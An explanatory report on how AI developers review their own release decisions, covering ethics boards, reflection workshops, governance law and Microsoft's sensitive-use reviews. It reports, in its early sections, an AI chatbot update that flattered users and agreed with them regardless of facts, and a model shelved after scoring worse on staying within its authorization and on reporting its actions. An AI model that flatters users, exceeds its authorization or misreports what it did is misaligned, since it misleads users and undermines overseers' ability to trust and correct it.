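# How AI Developers Check Their Own Decisions: Reflection Processes, Oversight Bodies and the Evidence on Them

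## How AI companies decide, and what reflection and oversight are meant to add

AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta largely decide for themselves what their systems may do and when to release them to the public. Laws in California and the European Union now require large developers to explain how they assess severe risks, but each company still judges its own models. Over the past decade, these companies have tried to make their decisions more careful and accountable by running workshops for engineers, setting up internal review teams and ethics boards, writing safety policies, and, in a few cases, giving outsiders a say over who sits on the board of directors.

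This report uses the following terms throughout. A *reflection process* is a planned step that requires decision-makers to examine their assumptions, the alternatives and the effects on others before proceeding. An *oversight body* is a group, inside or outside the company, whose job is to review the decisions of the company's leaders. A *stakeholder* is anyone whom those decisions materially affect, including workers, users and the public, whether or not they own shares. A body is *advisory* if the company may lawfully ignore its recommendations. A decision is *binding* if the company's charter, a contract or the law commits the company to carrying it out. The *release decision* is the choice of whether, when and to whom to make a model available. Most reflection processes and oversight bodies are meant to influence this decision.

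### One release decision

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, is unusually well documented. OpenAI published its own account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a week after the launch. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reconstructs the same events for The New York Times, which interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

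The engineers started with a model already trained on a large body of text. They trained it further on examples of good answers, then used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a scoring system rates them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. For this update, they added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. They trained many versions in slightly different ways and kept the few that did best on tests of intelligence and safety.

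Those safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly covered malicious users trying to get harmful help. OpenAI also measured hallucination and deception, mainly to track progress. It had no launch test for sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter people and agree with them regardless of the facts. Its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

The update then went through A/B testing, in which a company gives a new version to a small share of users and compares their behavior with everyone else's. A version known internally as HH stood out. Users preferred its answers and, according to four employees, were more likely to come back to it daily. That mattered to Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, who was overseeing the update. His team had begun tracking usage in early 2023, when some colleagues still wondered why anyone would care how often people used ChatGPT.

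HH also had to pass a review by Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, whose members talked to the model and thought it felt off. Three employees told the Times that the team opened a channel on Slack, the company's messaging service, to discuss HH's sycophancy. OpenAI, however, wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about tone and style. These accounts may both be true, if the team discussed sycophancy on Slack but the decision-makers heard a vaguer complaint. Either way, the decision-makers knew that experienced testers had doubts, but they also had good test scores and happy users, and they launched HH.

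The rollout finished on Friday, April 25, and users immediately complained that the chatbot was praising them too much. By Sunday night OpenAI had changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It has since described the launch as "the wrong call." The restored version was also one of the last couple of updates that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had publicly described as too sycophantic. OpenAI kept it because going back further would have lost gains in math, science and coding.

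Neither account gives the board of directors any part in the decision, which is unsurprising for a change that the company expected to be subtle. A more capable model goes through a longer process. *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) describes the process OpenAI had at that time. A Preparedness Team tested models for dangerous capabilities and reported to a Safety Advisory Group, which chose whether to send a case up to the company's leaders and directors. The leaders decided, and the board could veto their decisions. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, also commits the company not to deploy a model if the risk left after safeguards is too high, and to write down why it found the risk acceptable. But that framework concerns severe harm, such as an incident that kills more than 50 people or does $1 billion in damage,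 so it probably would not cover a flattering chatbot.

### Pressure, missing information and loyalty

In both accounts of the GPT-4o update, commercial pressure worked through the choice of metric, not through orders to testers to keep quiet. Once a company treats people's return to a product as a sign that the product is good, a model that hooks people looks like an improvement, and anyone who objects has to argue against a favorable metric. The pressure can also be more direct. In October 2025, after OpenAI had introduced a safer and less flattering model, Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a memo to all staff. He cited "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen," said the new version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to goals that included 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

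Pressure from rivals can even shape a company's written policy. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its safety policy to say that it might adjust its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism. One argument for such a clause is that a careful company may protect nobody if it loses its customers to a careless one, but every developer can make the same argument about its rivals.

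Missing information is a separate problem that also affects well-meaning people. In early 2025 OpenAI's investigations team was searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for signs of psychological distress in conversations, so the company could not see how many people were in trouble. Directors know even less, since many work part-time and depend on what management tells them, as Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) point out in *How to design an AI ethics board*. Caputo found a more serious version of this problem at OpenAI. The directors were supposed to check the chief executive using information from the Safety Advisory Group, but the chief executive appointed the group's members, only consulting the board, and nothing in the published policy protected them from removal. If the testers saw a danger and the group disagreed, it could recommend doing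 nothing.

Loyalty is the hardest of the three to document, because people seldom record what they decided not to say. Schuett and colleagues describe insiders who are torn between their values and their loyalty to the group, or who are simply afraid. In their example, an engineer finds a severe flaw, but the research lead wants to release anyway and threatens to fire the engineer. Some OpenAI employees spoke to the Times anonymously because they feared for their jobs. There is little evidence that loyalty or fear kept people quiet about the GPT-4o update itself, where the testers did speak up but were overruled.

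The same company decided the other way in September 2026, when it chose not to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. The model had been due to power ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex the following month. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one on staying within its authorization and one on reporting its actions, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*.

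After the 2025 rollback, OpenAI promised to let problems such as deception block a launch, and to act on testers' impressions even when the metrics looked good. The Astra decision is consistent with the first promise but doesn't test the second, because this time the metrics were bad.

### Who holds power in law

In an ordinary company, the shareholders elect the directors, the directors appoint and can dismiss the chief executive, and the chief executive runs the business. Directors owe the company fiduciary duties. They must inform themselves properly before deciding (the duty of care) and put the company's interests ahead of their own (the duty of loyalty). American courts rarely second-guess a decision that informed directors made in good faith and without a personal stake in it. So a board may lawfully release a profitable model, or hold it back because it thinks the release would be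 reckless and bad for the company in the long run. The law gives directors wide discretion, and how they use it depends a good deal on who can vote them out.

A nonprofit has no shareholders, and its directors owe their duty to a stated mission. It can own or control a business that has investors. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015, and its board kept control when it added a "capped-profit" arm in 2019 to raise money. Such a board can dismiss the business's chief executive without asking investors, but it cannot force investors to keep funding the developer or staff to keep working there, and the developer needs both.

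A public benefit corporation, or PBC, is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of the people the company materially affects, and a public purpose written into its charter. Anthropic is one, and OpenAI's business became one in October 2025. The form protects directors who want to put safety above profit but does much less to compel others to do so. Both companies are incorporated in Delaware, where shareholders still elect a PBC's board unless the charter says otherwise. Only shareholders with a minimum stake can sue over a failure to balance these interests, so a user who is harmed cannot sue on that ground.

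Some companies have therefore added oversight bodies. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect directors, and OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release.

### The theory behind reflection

Reflection processes are an attempt to make people think harder about decisions, which legal power alone doesn't do. Their usual theoretical basis is a 2013 paper by Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten, *Developing a framework for responsible innovation*. The paper was mainly about publicly funded science, and one of its cases was a British plan to test equipment for cooling the climate. It argued that because rules usually arrive after a technology has taken shape, when changing it has become expensive, scientists and funders should take on some of the responsibility earlier. It divided this work into four parts.

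*Anticipation* means systematically asking "what if?" to find plausible consequences rather than to predict the future. *Reflexivity* means people and institutions examining their own assumptions and commitments, and considering that others might frame the problem differently. *Inclusion* means involving people beyond the usual experts and backers, for example through citizens' panels or lay members on committees. *Responsiveness* is the capacity to change direction based on what the other three reveal.

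OpenAI's history shows why it helps to consider responding to harm separately from anticipating it. In 2020 its researchers looked into Replika, an app that used OpenAI's technology to provide artificial companions, and found users who said they relied on those companions to manage depression and suicidal thoughts. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher, tested how the underlying model handled questions about suicide and eating disorders, and sometimes got disturbing, detailed guidance. Staff debated the issue in memos. OpenAI and Replika eventually parted ways, and in 2021 OpenAI barred developers from using its tools for adult content. The company had anticipated harm and, for a while, responded to it. Four years later it shipped a chatbot that told people what they wanted to hear. Krueger told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the harm had been foreseen.

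The framework has a gap when it is applied to a company instead of public science. A research council can withhold a grant until the scientists have reflected, but a product team faces no equivalent requirement unless the company creates one. The person asked to reflect on a launch may also have a usage target to meet. Reflection may still change what that person wants to do, but experiments are needed to test whether it does.

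### Five choices in designing an ethics board

Schuett and colleagues provide the most useful guide to oversight bodies. They use "ethics board" for any collective body intended to promote an organization's ethical behavior, and they set out five choices a company has to make.

The first is the board's *responsibilities*, because a board can only stop what it reviews. It might advise the directors on strategy, review releases and publications, help assess risks, check how the company manages risk overall, interpret the company's ethical principles, or hear from whistleblowers. A board that reviewed only major launches would not have seen the April 2025 update. But if the board's remit is wide, other teams may do their own checks less thoroughly because they think the board will catch whatever they miss, which is dangerous when the board only has time for a quick look.

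*Legal structure* is the choice between an internal and an external board. An internal board consists of employees. They know how the company works and can find things out informally, but management can disband the board at will, and its members have careers to protect. An external board belongs to a separate legal entity and deals with the company under a contract. Its members can be blunter, and the contract can make their decisions binding. However, they get information more slowly, and Schuett and colleagues expect few companies to agree to such an arrangement. An internal board is therefore more likely to notice a problem early but less able to stop something that management wants.

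*Membership* covers who appoints people, for how long, and on what grounds they can lose their seats. A company that picks every new member can gradually steer a board without ever overruling it. The paper therefore recommends that boards choose their own later members and that nobody lose a seat over the substance of a decision. Members' time matters as much as their expertise, because two hours a week is enough to comment on a principle but far too little to check a safety evaluation. The options range from full-time work to an hour or two a week, and in 2023 no external board seemed to require full-time members.

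*Decision-making* covers rules such as what majority or quorum a board needs and who may call a meeting. These rules affect whether a board can act in time. The GPT-4o update went from launch to rollback in under a week, so a board that met quarterly, or only when the company invited it, would have learned of it afterwards. If a board needs a large majority to object, a divided board cannot stop a launch, but if the launch needs the board's approval, the same division stops it.

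The most important choice in designing an oversight board is whether its decisions bind the company. If a binding decision rests on a contract, the board can't make the company comply, and a company that defies it owes compensation at most. Rights that come from the charter or a special class of shares are usually stronger, because a court can enforce them directly. In 2023 only Meta's Oversight Board could make binding decisions, and its binding decisions concerned posts on Facebook and Instagram. An advisory board has to rely on publicity, resignations, or employees threatening to leave, all of which depend on people outside the boardroom caring.

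Finally, a board needs *resources*, meaning money, information and access to outside experts. A company that pays its board directly can use the money as leverage, so there is a case for funding the board several years ahead through a trust. Information is harder to secure, because the company can withhold it, delay it or bury it in a long document. Schuett and colleagues recommend cross-checking sources, since reports from management may be too positive and those from whistleblowers too negative. They say internal auditors and outside assessors are likely to be the most objective.

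They think other parts of a company could do everything an ethics board does. They see the board as an extra layer of defense, and most of its value depends on whether its members are willing and able to pursue the mission. Caputo is more skeptical of bodies that operate only at the top, and wants protection for the safety staff below them as well, modeled on independent government agencies. Governors of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, serve staggered 14-year terms, the president can remove them only for cause, and the bank funds itself from interest on securities it holds. An AI company could likewise let its board ratify appointments to safety teams, protect the members from dismissal, and fund the teams from money that doesn't depend on the company's growth. Caputo accepts that this would slow decisions down and take resources from useful products, and thinks outside regulation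 would still be necessary.

### Five questions, and what counts as evidence

The arrangements that companies have actually built differ so much that comparing them takes a common set of questions.

1. **Does the body get the information?** It needs to hear about a decision while the decision is still open, and from someone other than the person who wants it approved.
2. **Can it refuse?** Some bodies can stop a release, some can only delay it or object in public, and some can do no more than send a memo.
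3. **Who can dismiss it?** If the answer is the executive under review, members will know that when they vote.
4. **Has it time and staff?** A veto is worth little to people who can't examine what they are approving.
5. **Does it survive a conflict?** No charter can answer this. It takes a case in which the body wanted one thing and the company, its investors or its employees badly wanted another.

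A good score on all five would show that a body has power, but not that it does any good. The most direct evidence of that good is a changed decision, ideally with a record of what the company planned, what the body objected to, and what the company then did. The Astra case has part of this, since a launch was on its way and did not happen. But Jain's explanation rests on test results, which can't settle whether the company would have launched without an oversight body. A changed decision can also be a worse one, if it keeps something useful from people without improving safety, or it can fail to last. OpenAI's 2021 ban on adult content for developers was a real change, but in October 2025 Altman announced that adult users would soon be able to have erotic conversations with ChatGPT.

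Evidence of an avoided harm is better still, but much harder to get because it requires a comparison. After OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, its staff estimated that 0.07% of users, equivalent to some 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Hill and Valentino-DeVries give no matching figure from before the switch, so readers can't tell whether the rate fell. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit, and psychiatrists at Stanford did compare the two models. They found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems, though still poor at noticing harmful patterns over a long conversation. This is decent evidence that the product became safer, but it doesn't show which part of OpenAI's process was responsible.

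The existence of an oversight body is not evidence that it changes a company's decisions. OpenAI had a newly formed council of outside mental health experts when Altman announced the return of erotic content. The company said it would ask the council how such content might affect users, but it made the announcement first. Praise from a body's members is also weak evidence, even when it is sincere, because they have given the body their time and often their reputation. They also see only the discussions they took part in, not what the company would have decided without them.

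A lack of vetoes is weak evidence that a review board has no effect. Engineers who expect a tough review may drop a bad idea before anyone writes it down, so a board that never rejects anything might be either useless or an effective deterrent. To tell which, researchers need early drafts, abandoned plans, or staff who are willing to talk about them.

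## Reflection exercises tested on researchers and engineers

Reflection exercises are easier to study than review boards. The person running an exercise is often in the room when somebody changes their mind, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a board has made anyone drop a bad idea. Researchers have tried these exercises in university laboratories, a grant program, classrooms and a few companies. They have seen participants change real decisions, but have rarely compared them with similar people who didn't do the exercise.

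### An outsider in the laboratory

Socio-technical integration research, or STIR, puts a social scientist or philosopher in a laboratory for weeks or months to talk with the scientists there about decisions they are still making. Erik Fisher of Arizona State University developed the method during a 33-month study of an engineering laboratory, and it is now a standard way to put responsible innovation into practice.

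Fisher calls the goal *midstream modulation*. Governments decide upstream which research to fund, and regulators deal with the products downstream. In between, scientists make many small choices that shape the technology. The project's page, *Sociotechnical Integration Research*, divides modulation into three stages. In the *de facto* stage, social and ethical factors affect the work before anyone remarks on them. In the *reflexive* stage, the scientists notice these factors, and in the *deliberative* stage, they take them into account more explicitly when they decide.

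To help people progress, the outsider regularly discusses four parts of a current decision with a scientist: the opportunity for a choice, the relevant considerations, the alternatives, and the possible outcomes.

In an invented example, an engineer at an AI company is preparing web pages to train a language model. A filter scores each page for quality, and the engineer has to set the cutoff below which the company discards pages. The outsider starts with the *opportunity* and asks what there is to decide. The engineer says there isn't really anything, because the cutoff was 0.6 last time and will be 0.6 again. When they turn to *considerations*, the engineer mentions the cost of computing and the model's results on standard tests. The outsider asks who wrote the pages that score below 0.6. The engineer doesn't know, but remembers that an older filter marked down people writing in their second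 language. That third consideration leads them to some *alternatives*: lower the cutoff, set different cutoffs for different kinds of site, or read 300 rejected pages before choosing. They discuss the *outcomes* last. Reading the pages would take an afternoon and might turn up nothing. Keeping 0.6 takes no extra work today, but the model may understand some people less well, and retraining it would be very expensive. The engineer decides to read the pages.

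The outsider in this example recommends nothing and has no power over the engineer, who could have kept 0.6 without penalty. In the field notes, the number of considerations would increase from two to three and the number of options from one to four.

Fisher's first study was meant only to make researchers aware that they could decide differently. One of them still changed several decisions, according to *Nanotechnology and Society*, a web page about the research. *STIR* (Fisher and Guston, 2012) reports on a larger project to test whether other people could get similar results with less time and labor. Ten doctoral students were each to work in two comparable laboratories.

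Scientists often told the students that there was nothing to discuss. "We don't really make decisions around here," one laboratory director told Shannon Conley, a political scientist. Another participant in the same study said at the end of an exercise, "I guess this really is a decision!"

Some scientists later changed what they did. After Daan Schuurbiers asked critical questions about safety during a laboratory presentation, several people started wearing lab coats again. Bastien Miorin discussed the disposal of nanomaterials with a researcher who called the conversation "a waste of time" and dismissed the public's possible concerns. Soon afterwards the researcher stopped throwing nanomaterials into the municipal waste and called a meeting about whether they were hazardous, but the group couldn't settle the question.

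Paul Ellwood's example is harder to count as a success for ethics. A scientist was testing whether nanoparticles in dishwasher detergent stick to plates. He or she found nothing in the wet cycle, but got revealing results after switching to the dry cycle, an idea that had come up in an earlier exercise with Ellwood. The switch may well have improved the research, but any thoughtful colleague might have prompted it.

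A year and a half after Schuurbiers left, the director of one of the laboratories said that only some of the changes had lasted. The director thought changes lasted only when they were related to the student's own research motivations. This is discouraging for AI companies, where some of the most important changes would delay a product that the team badly wants to ship.

STIR provides better evidence than a satisfaction survey because the outsider watches people work over time and can see what they do differently. But scientists often change their methods without an outsider's help, and the person who reported a change had usually hoped to prompt it.

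### A review that holds up the money

Applicants to one of Stanford University's main AI grant programs can't receive their money until they have completed the university's Ethics and Society Review.

American universities already have institutional review boards, which protect people who take part in research. But under federal rules, these boards should not consider the long-range effects of applying a study's findings, and many AI projects have no human subjects at all. In *ESR* (2021), Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues describe how they set up the Review to fill this gap and what happened in its first year.

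Applicants submit a short statement with their proposal. They describe the risks to society as a whole, to groups within it and to the rest of the world. They must also set out principles that anyone in their field should follow to reduce those risks, and explain how their own design applies them. The organizers added this requirement because early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely.

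The funder picks the proposals it wants to support on scientific merit and forwards them to a panel of academics, from computer scientists to anthropologists. At least two panelists read each proposal, one from the broad field and one with a different perspective. They rate their concern from 1 to 5 and write comments, but applicants see only the comments. The panel then meets to discuss the most troubling projects. It clears some proposals immediately and asks the other applicants to respond, by email or in a meeting, until they have a reasonable plan. It then sends the funder its recommendation, which can be rejection as a last resort. Applicants must go through the review, but the funder makes the final decision.

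One team wanted to build AI tutors for schools. The panel asked whether schools would use the research to justify replacing teachers, and whether the data would represent students from different backgrounds. It also pointed out that a system trained to keep students engaged might concentrate on the students least likely to drop out anyway. The team committed to designing for a classroom with a teacher present, testing the system with diverse groups, and working with experts in educational equity.

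The Review got less from a team developing sensors to detect stress at work. In their statement, the researchers acknowledged that oppressive employers could misuse the technology, but promised little beyond taking privacy seriously. After further discussion, they agreed to explain the privacy-preserving parts of their design in every paper. Those explanations might influence other researchers, but an employer who wants to monitor staff can leave those parts out.

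In its first year the Review handled 41 proposals. It sent back all six large ones and 10 of the 35 smaller "seed" grants, three of them more than once, and eventually supported every project. In 26 of the 35 seed proposals, the panelists raised at least one issue that the applicants had missed.

Bernstein and colleagues then surveyed the lead researchers on the seed grants and received answers about 23 of the 35 projects. Of those who replied, 58% said the process had influenced their project's design, as did 67% of those whose proposals the panel had sent back. All respondents were willing to go through the process again, although 37% of those whose proposals the panel had cleared immediately would do so only if they had to.

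These numbers are small, and Stanford University's *Ethics and Society Review* page gives a 95% confidence interval of 37% to 77% for the share who felt influenced. That range accounts for chance but not for the possibility that people who liked the process were more likely to respond. If none of the 12 projects that did not respond had changed, the share would be around 40%.

The interviews make the 58% look less impressive. For many respondents, "influenced the design" seems to have meant that they had thought harder about it. Of the 16 researchers interviewed, four could name a concrete change, and two of those changes were significant. One engineer was considering turning a project on well-being in buildings into one mainly about privacy. Another six researchers expected some influence but were at too early a stage to name a change. Five thought nothing had changed, and one could no longer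 act on the panel's advice because the data had already been collected.

Another engineer said a team spent two hours thinking up bad uses for its own technology, because the panel would read the statement and they didn't want to seem to have missed something obvious. So some of the benefit may come before the panel responds. The panel was less helpful with the decision that often follows, which is whether a project's benefits outweigh its harms. A medical researcher complained that it hadn't helped them judge this.

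By November 2024 the Review had grown to cover more than 160 proposals, over 250 researchers and $67 million in funding, according to Stanford HAI (2024), the university's AI institute. The institute gave these figures in a letter encouraging the National Science Foundation to consider similar steps. Bias was a risk in 80% of the institute's projects and deliberate misuse in 61%.

In the letter's most convincing example, a team was building a model to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic. An example in the Review's instructions helped them realize that somebody could use the model to find poisons. They proposed to publicize its intended uses and monitor how people used it, but the panel wanted stronger measures. The researchers consulted federal policymakers, industry leaders and other scientists, concluded that existing guidance was inadequate, and voluntarily came back for more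 help. The Review then began developing a framework for preventing the misuse of AI in biomedicine. This account comes from the people who run the process, but it includes a danger, a weak first remedy and a further response.

Bernstein and colleagues suggest that companies could attach a similar review to resources they allocate internally, such as permission to hire. At an AI company, computing power would be an obvious candidate.

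### Moral exercises and a compulsory method

Two smaller studies examined exercises that people do together. In *Exploring Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of AI systems*, Crafa and Scantamburlo (2025) tested a structured discussion inspired partly by how early monastic communities made decisions. It is meant to develop the judgment of people who oversee AI without telling them which answer is right.

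In July 2024, 13 employees of an Italian digital services company spent half a day examining a real product, an AI assistant for searching the company's internal documents. Each person wrote down possible risks and recommendations, then chose the most important of each. They sat in a circle, and each person read their choices aloud without comment while the others took notes. Each person then picked someone else's recommendation. Small groups then drew up shortlists, which they combined into a ranking. There was strong agreement that a committee from several disciplines should monitor the tool's quality.

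In the questionnaire afterwards, the employees gave the exercise an average of 4.2 out of 5 for stimulating ethical reflection and 4.8 for usefulness. The company also used a report on the results to guide the assistant's further development. Crafa and Scantamburlo don't identify a feature that changed as a result, and they acknowledge that the effect on the participants is hard to measure.

The other two pilots were 90-minute versions without the final group stage, one with 20 people at an AI ethics workshop and one with 15 students. Neither produced questionnaire scores. The workshop participants tended to use stock phrases such as "human in the loop," perhaps because the fictional university tutor they were discussing had little to do with their own lives. One student would have put sustainability first if working alone, but the group settled on shared concerns such as data privacy. Reading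 aloud gave everyone a turn, but managers still outranked programmers. Some of the company's employees thought reading aloud made their voices more equal, while others worried about hierarchy.

One employee wrote that it was hard to persuade clients and colleagues to adopt ethical ways of working because these were "often at odds with the way we do business." The employee had hoped the exercise would allow an unfiltered conversation about this conflict. An exercise that covers a product's risks but not the business model will miss some of the reasons people build risky products.

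Participants in the company pilot generally enjoyed it, but the Finnish students in *Implementing AI Ethics in Practice* (Vakkuri and Kemell, 2019) mostly did not enjoy their exercise. Five teams of four or five undergraduates designed futuristic products during a ten-week course and had to use RESOLVEDD, a nine-step method from business ethics for working through an ethical problem and justifying the decision. The method lets users draw on whatever values or ethical theory they choose. Vakkuri and Kemell interviewed each team after the course.

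The students said they cared more about finishing on time, making something workable and beating the other teams. One team called the method "a burden" and tended to remember it only after designing something. Several teams worked out their ethical problems in ordinary conversation and then fitted the results into the required format.

Still, the requirement led the teams to leave a written record of their decisions and reasons, and Vakkuri and Kemell concluded that the teams felt more responsible for what they were making. One team worried about misuse of its vehicle and decided to register owners biometrically so that nobody else could drive it. But the method didn't settle who would be accountable if something went wrong, and some students said the question hardly applied to a prototype.

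Vakkuri and Kemell also concluded that commitment to RESOLVEDD disappears once the outside pressure ends. None of the teams had come to want to keep using it, but the researchers interviewed them only once and did not observe what the students did on later projects. They also could not tell whether the method itself had helped, since another method, or just time set aside for talking, might have worked as well.

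### Trials inside AI companies

Google's Moral Imagination workshops are probably the largest program of this kind at an AI company. *Epistemic Trust as a Mechanism for Ethics Integration* (Lange, Keeling and colleagues, 2026) draws on more than 70 workshops held between 2019 and 2025, with about 1,000 participants from product and research teams.

A workshop usually takes one or two days. Facilitators first talk to a team member and write a story about how the team's technology might cause ethical problems. Team members then play users, regulators, affected communities or people trying to abuse the system. They discuss which values are at stake and what they are unsure about, and may question whether to pursue the project at all. They end by writing "Responsibility Objectives" for the team's ordinary planning documents. *Engaging Engineering Teams Through Moral Imagination* (2023), an earlier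 account based on more than 50 workshops, presents the method as a complement to a company's other efforts.

Lange and colleagues mainly wanted to understand why engineers take some ethics workshops seriously and dismiss others. They concluded that engineers need to find the material relevant and the facilitators credible, and to feel that they can speak freely and act on what they decide. These observations are useful and draw on a lot of experience. But the program had no formal outcome measures, and facilitators followed up only where they could, so it is impossible to say how often teams kept their objectives or whether anyone abandoned a project they would otherwise have finished.

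The workshops were also voluntary, partly because Lange and colleagues think compulsory ethics work can feel imposed from outside. Bernstein and colleagues worry more that voluntary processes reach only people who already care. RESOLVEDD partly supports both views, since the students resented the requirement but did discuss ethics. For decisions that could seriously harm people outside the company, a compulsory process seems better. Google's facilitators have no data on the teams that declined, and those teams may have needed the workshop most.

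Two experiments used AI to guide the reflection. In *PerspectiveCoach* (2026), 18 professional web developers discussed design decisions with a chatbot that encouraged them to consider marginalized users, then rated how much the chatbot had deepened their reflection. They were imagining that they worked at a large social media company, so no real launch depended on their decisions. In *Ethics Training Agents* (2026), 15 small groups discussed technology design with AI agents, which appeared to make participants aware of a wider range of ethical issues. One participant said that just having the chance to discuss ethics had this effect, which raises the same doubt as the Finnish study about how much the tool itself contributed.

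No controlled trial of a reflection exercise inside an AI company appears to have been published. The Google program comes closest in setting and scale, but it has no comparison group of teams that carried on as usual.

### What self-reports can establish

People who have just spent hours on an ethics exercise have reasons to speak well of it, just as members of an oversight body have reasons to speak well of theirs. They may also have been more interested in ethics to begin with. A few of Stanford's applicants, for example, chose the grant program because it included the Review. Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure researchers' attitudes beforehand.

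Greater awareness doesn't necessarily change conduct, either. *Training Ethically Responsible AI Researchers* (Yuan, Vanea et al., 2020) describes an Oxford doctoral program whose students assess the ethical impact of their own projects. Its evidence is the reflections of two students, who are also its lead authors, and it leaves open whether the training will produce ethically responsible researchers.

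Defenders of reflection exercises can reasonably reply that the best time to influence a technology is before anyone has collected the data or chosen what to measure, and that a choice made that early leaves few other traces. If a team thinks of a better dataset on its second day, there may be no old plan to compare with the new one, and only the team knows what it would have done otherwise. Waiting for a more visible decision could make the advice useless, as the case of the Stanford researcher who had already collected the data shows.

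This explains why researchers rely on self-reports, but it doesn't make the reports more accurate. Early choices can also be recorded if someone arranges it. Stanford has applicants' original statements, the panel's comments and the commitments that followed. The Review also planned to examine projects annually through researchers' grant reports, which would let it check whether, for example, the tutoring team tested its system with diverse groups. Counting how many commitments were kept would be much more informative than another survey.

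The studies are also more informative about overlooked problems than about problems that people have noticed and decided to accept. STIR's scientists often hadn't realized they were making a decision, whereas OpenAI's managers launched the GPT-4o update knowing that testers had doubts. An exercise that produces a longer list of considerations might have helped the engineers who planned the safety tests months earlier to think of sycophancy, but it is much less clear that it would have changed the managers' minds.

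A company could test a workshop by offering it to 40 teams and randomly choosing 20 to go first. After a few months, reviewers who didn't know which teams had attended could compare the teams' design documents, the tests they had added and the features they had dropped. The same approach would work for a pre-mortem, in which a team imagines that its project has failed and explains why, or a red-team review, in which colleagues attack a plan. With only 20 teams in each group, the trial would miss small effects, and teams might share ideas. But it would separate the effect of the exercise from the enthusiasm of volunteers, and AI companies already run randomized comparisons on their users.

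## Microsoft's internal reviews and the experience of ethics staff

Microsoft began building a review system for AI in 2017. Employees must report any project that could seriously affect people's lives, and a central office then decides what the team has to do before going ahead. These requirements are binding, whereas a workshop can only change what engineers want to do. Microsoft has occasionally turned down customers as a result of these reviews.

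### How a project reaches the reviewers

Eric Horvitz, a senior researcher at Microsoft, and Brad Smith, its president, founded the Aether committee in 2016 to advise the company on AI ethics. *Aether Committee*, a page on Horvitz's website, traces its history. In 2017 one of its working groups wrote criteria for deciding which uses of AI were "sensitive," and Aether then started reviewing such uses case by case. In 2019 it helped create the Office of Responsible AI, which took over the reviews and now oversees the company's AI rules, the Responsible AI Standard. Aether now mostly advises on new technology. It organized studies of GPT-4 and the coding tool GitHub Copilot months before their general release.

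A team building an AI system uses Microsoft's impact assessment template to describe how its own system will solve the problem, who the stakeholders are, and how each of them might benefit or be harmed. Microsoft's guide to the template also covers fairness, the readiness of the technology and the role of humans.

The form also has to establish whether the project is a restricted or a sensitive use. *Restricted uses* are those on which the Office of Responsible AI has already placed specific limits, according to Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025). Microsoft added restricted uses when the European Union banned practices such as social scoring, according to its *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025). *Sensitive uses* need case-by-case review. A system is sensitive if its use or foreseeable misuse could seriously affect someone's legal status or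 opportunities in life, injure them physically or psychologically, or restrict their human rights. Software that helps decide which patients get care first would qualify, and so would a factory safety alarm, because workers could get hurt if it failed.

Under the 2022 version of Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard, teams must report sensitive uses to the Office, meet any extra requirements from the review, and recheck their systems against the definitions at least once a year. The process depends on someone recognizing a sensitive use. In 2020, more than 145,000 employees took a compulsory course that covered the process, according to Microsoft (2021).

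Microsoft's *Put responsible AI frameworks in action*, a training page for other organizations, describes one case from beginning to end. A law enforcement agency wanted to use facial recognition to identify drivers at traffic stops, check prisoners in, and confirm prisoners' identities as they moved around the prison. A Microsoft employee reported all three uses. The report went to a Responsible AI Champ, someone in an ordinary team who also helps colleagues apply the rules. The Champ and the Office of Responsible AI gathered the facts, then passed the case to the Sensitive Uses working group, which was part of Aether at the time.

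The group refused to support the traffic stops. Facial recognition makes more mistakes outdoors and is more likely to misidentify women and minorities, so police might arrest the wrong people. The group let Microsoft develop a trial system for the prison, provided that people stayed in control of it, and that the agency trained its staff and came back to Microsoft before using the system for anything else.

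Microsoft has described what seems to be the same case in slightly different ways. In 2021 it wrote that it had turned down a deal with a California police department. According to the training page, the customer decided not to pursue the traffic stops after Microsoft explained its objections. In 2019 Smith told a conference that Microsoft had refused to sell to the California agency and to a foreign city that wanted facial recognition on cameras in public spaces, GeekWire reported. In every version, Microsoft would not supply the system for police patrols.

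If a case is new and important enough, Microsoft's senior leaders make the decision. Executives also supervise the whole program through a Responsible AI Council that meets quarterly. Smith leads it with Kevin Scott, who, as chief technology officer and executive vice president of AI, also has a large stake in getting AI products to customers. A committee of the board of directors hears about the program's progress. In Schuett and colleagues' terms, this arrangement is an internal board, and its reviewers can't overrule the people who run the company.

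### What the reviews have changed

The Sensitive Uses team received more than 450 cases between July 2025 and June 2026, and more than 1,900 since 2019, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026). It handled just over 200 in its first year and a half. More than 30% of the latest cases involved AI agents or other software that acts with some autonomy, and nearly 30% involved systems built for particular customers. Nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features also went through a more routine check, in which a team answers a few factual questions and software sends the team the relevant requirements.

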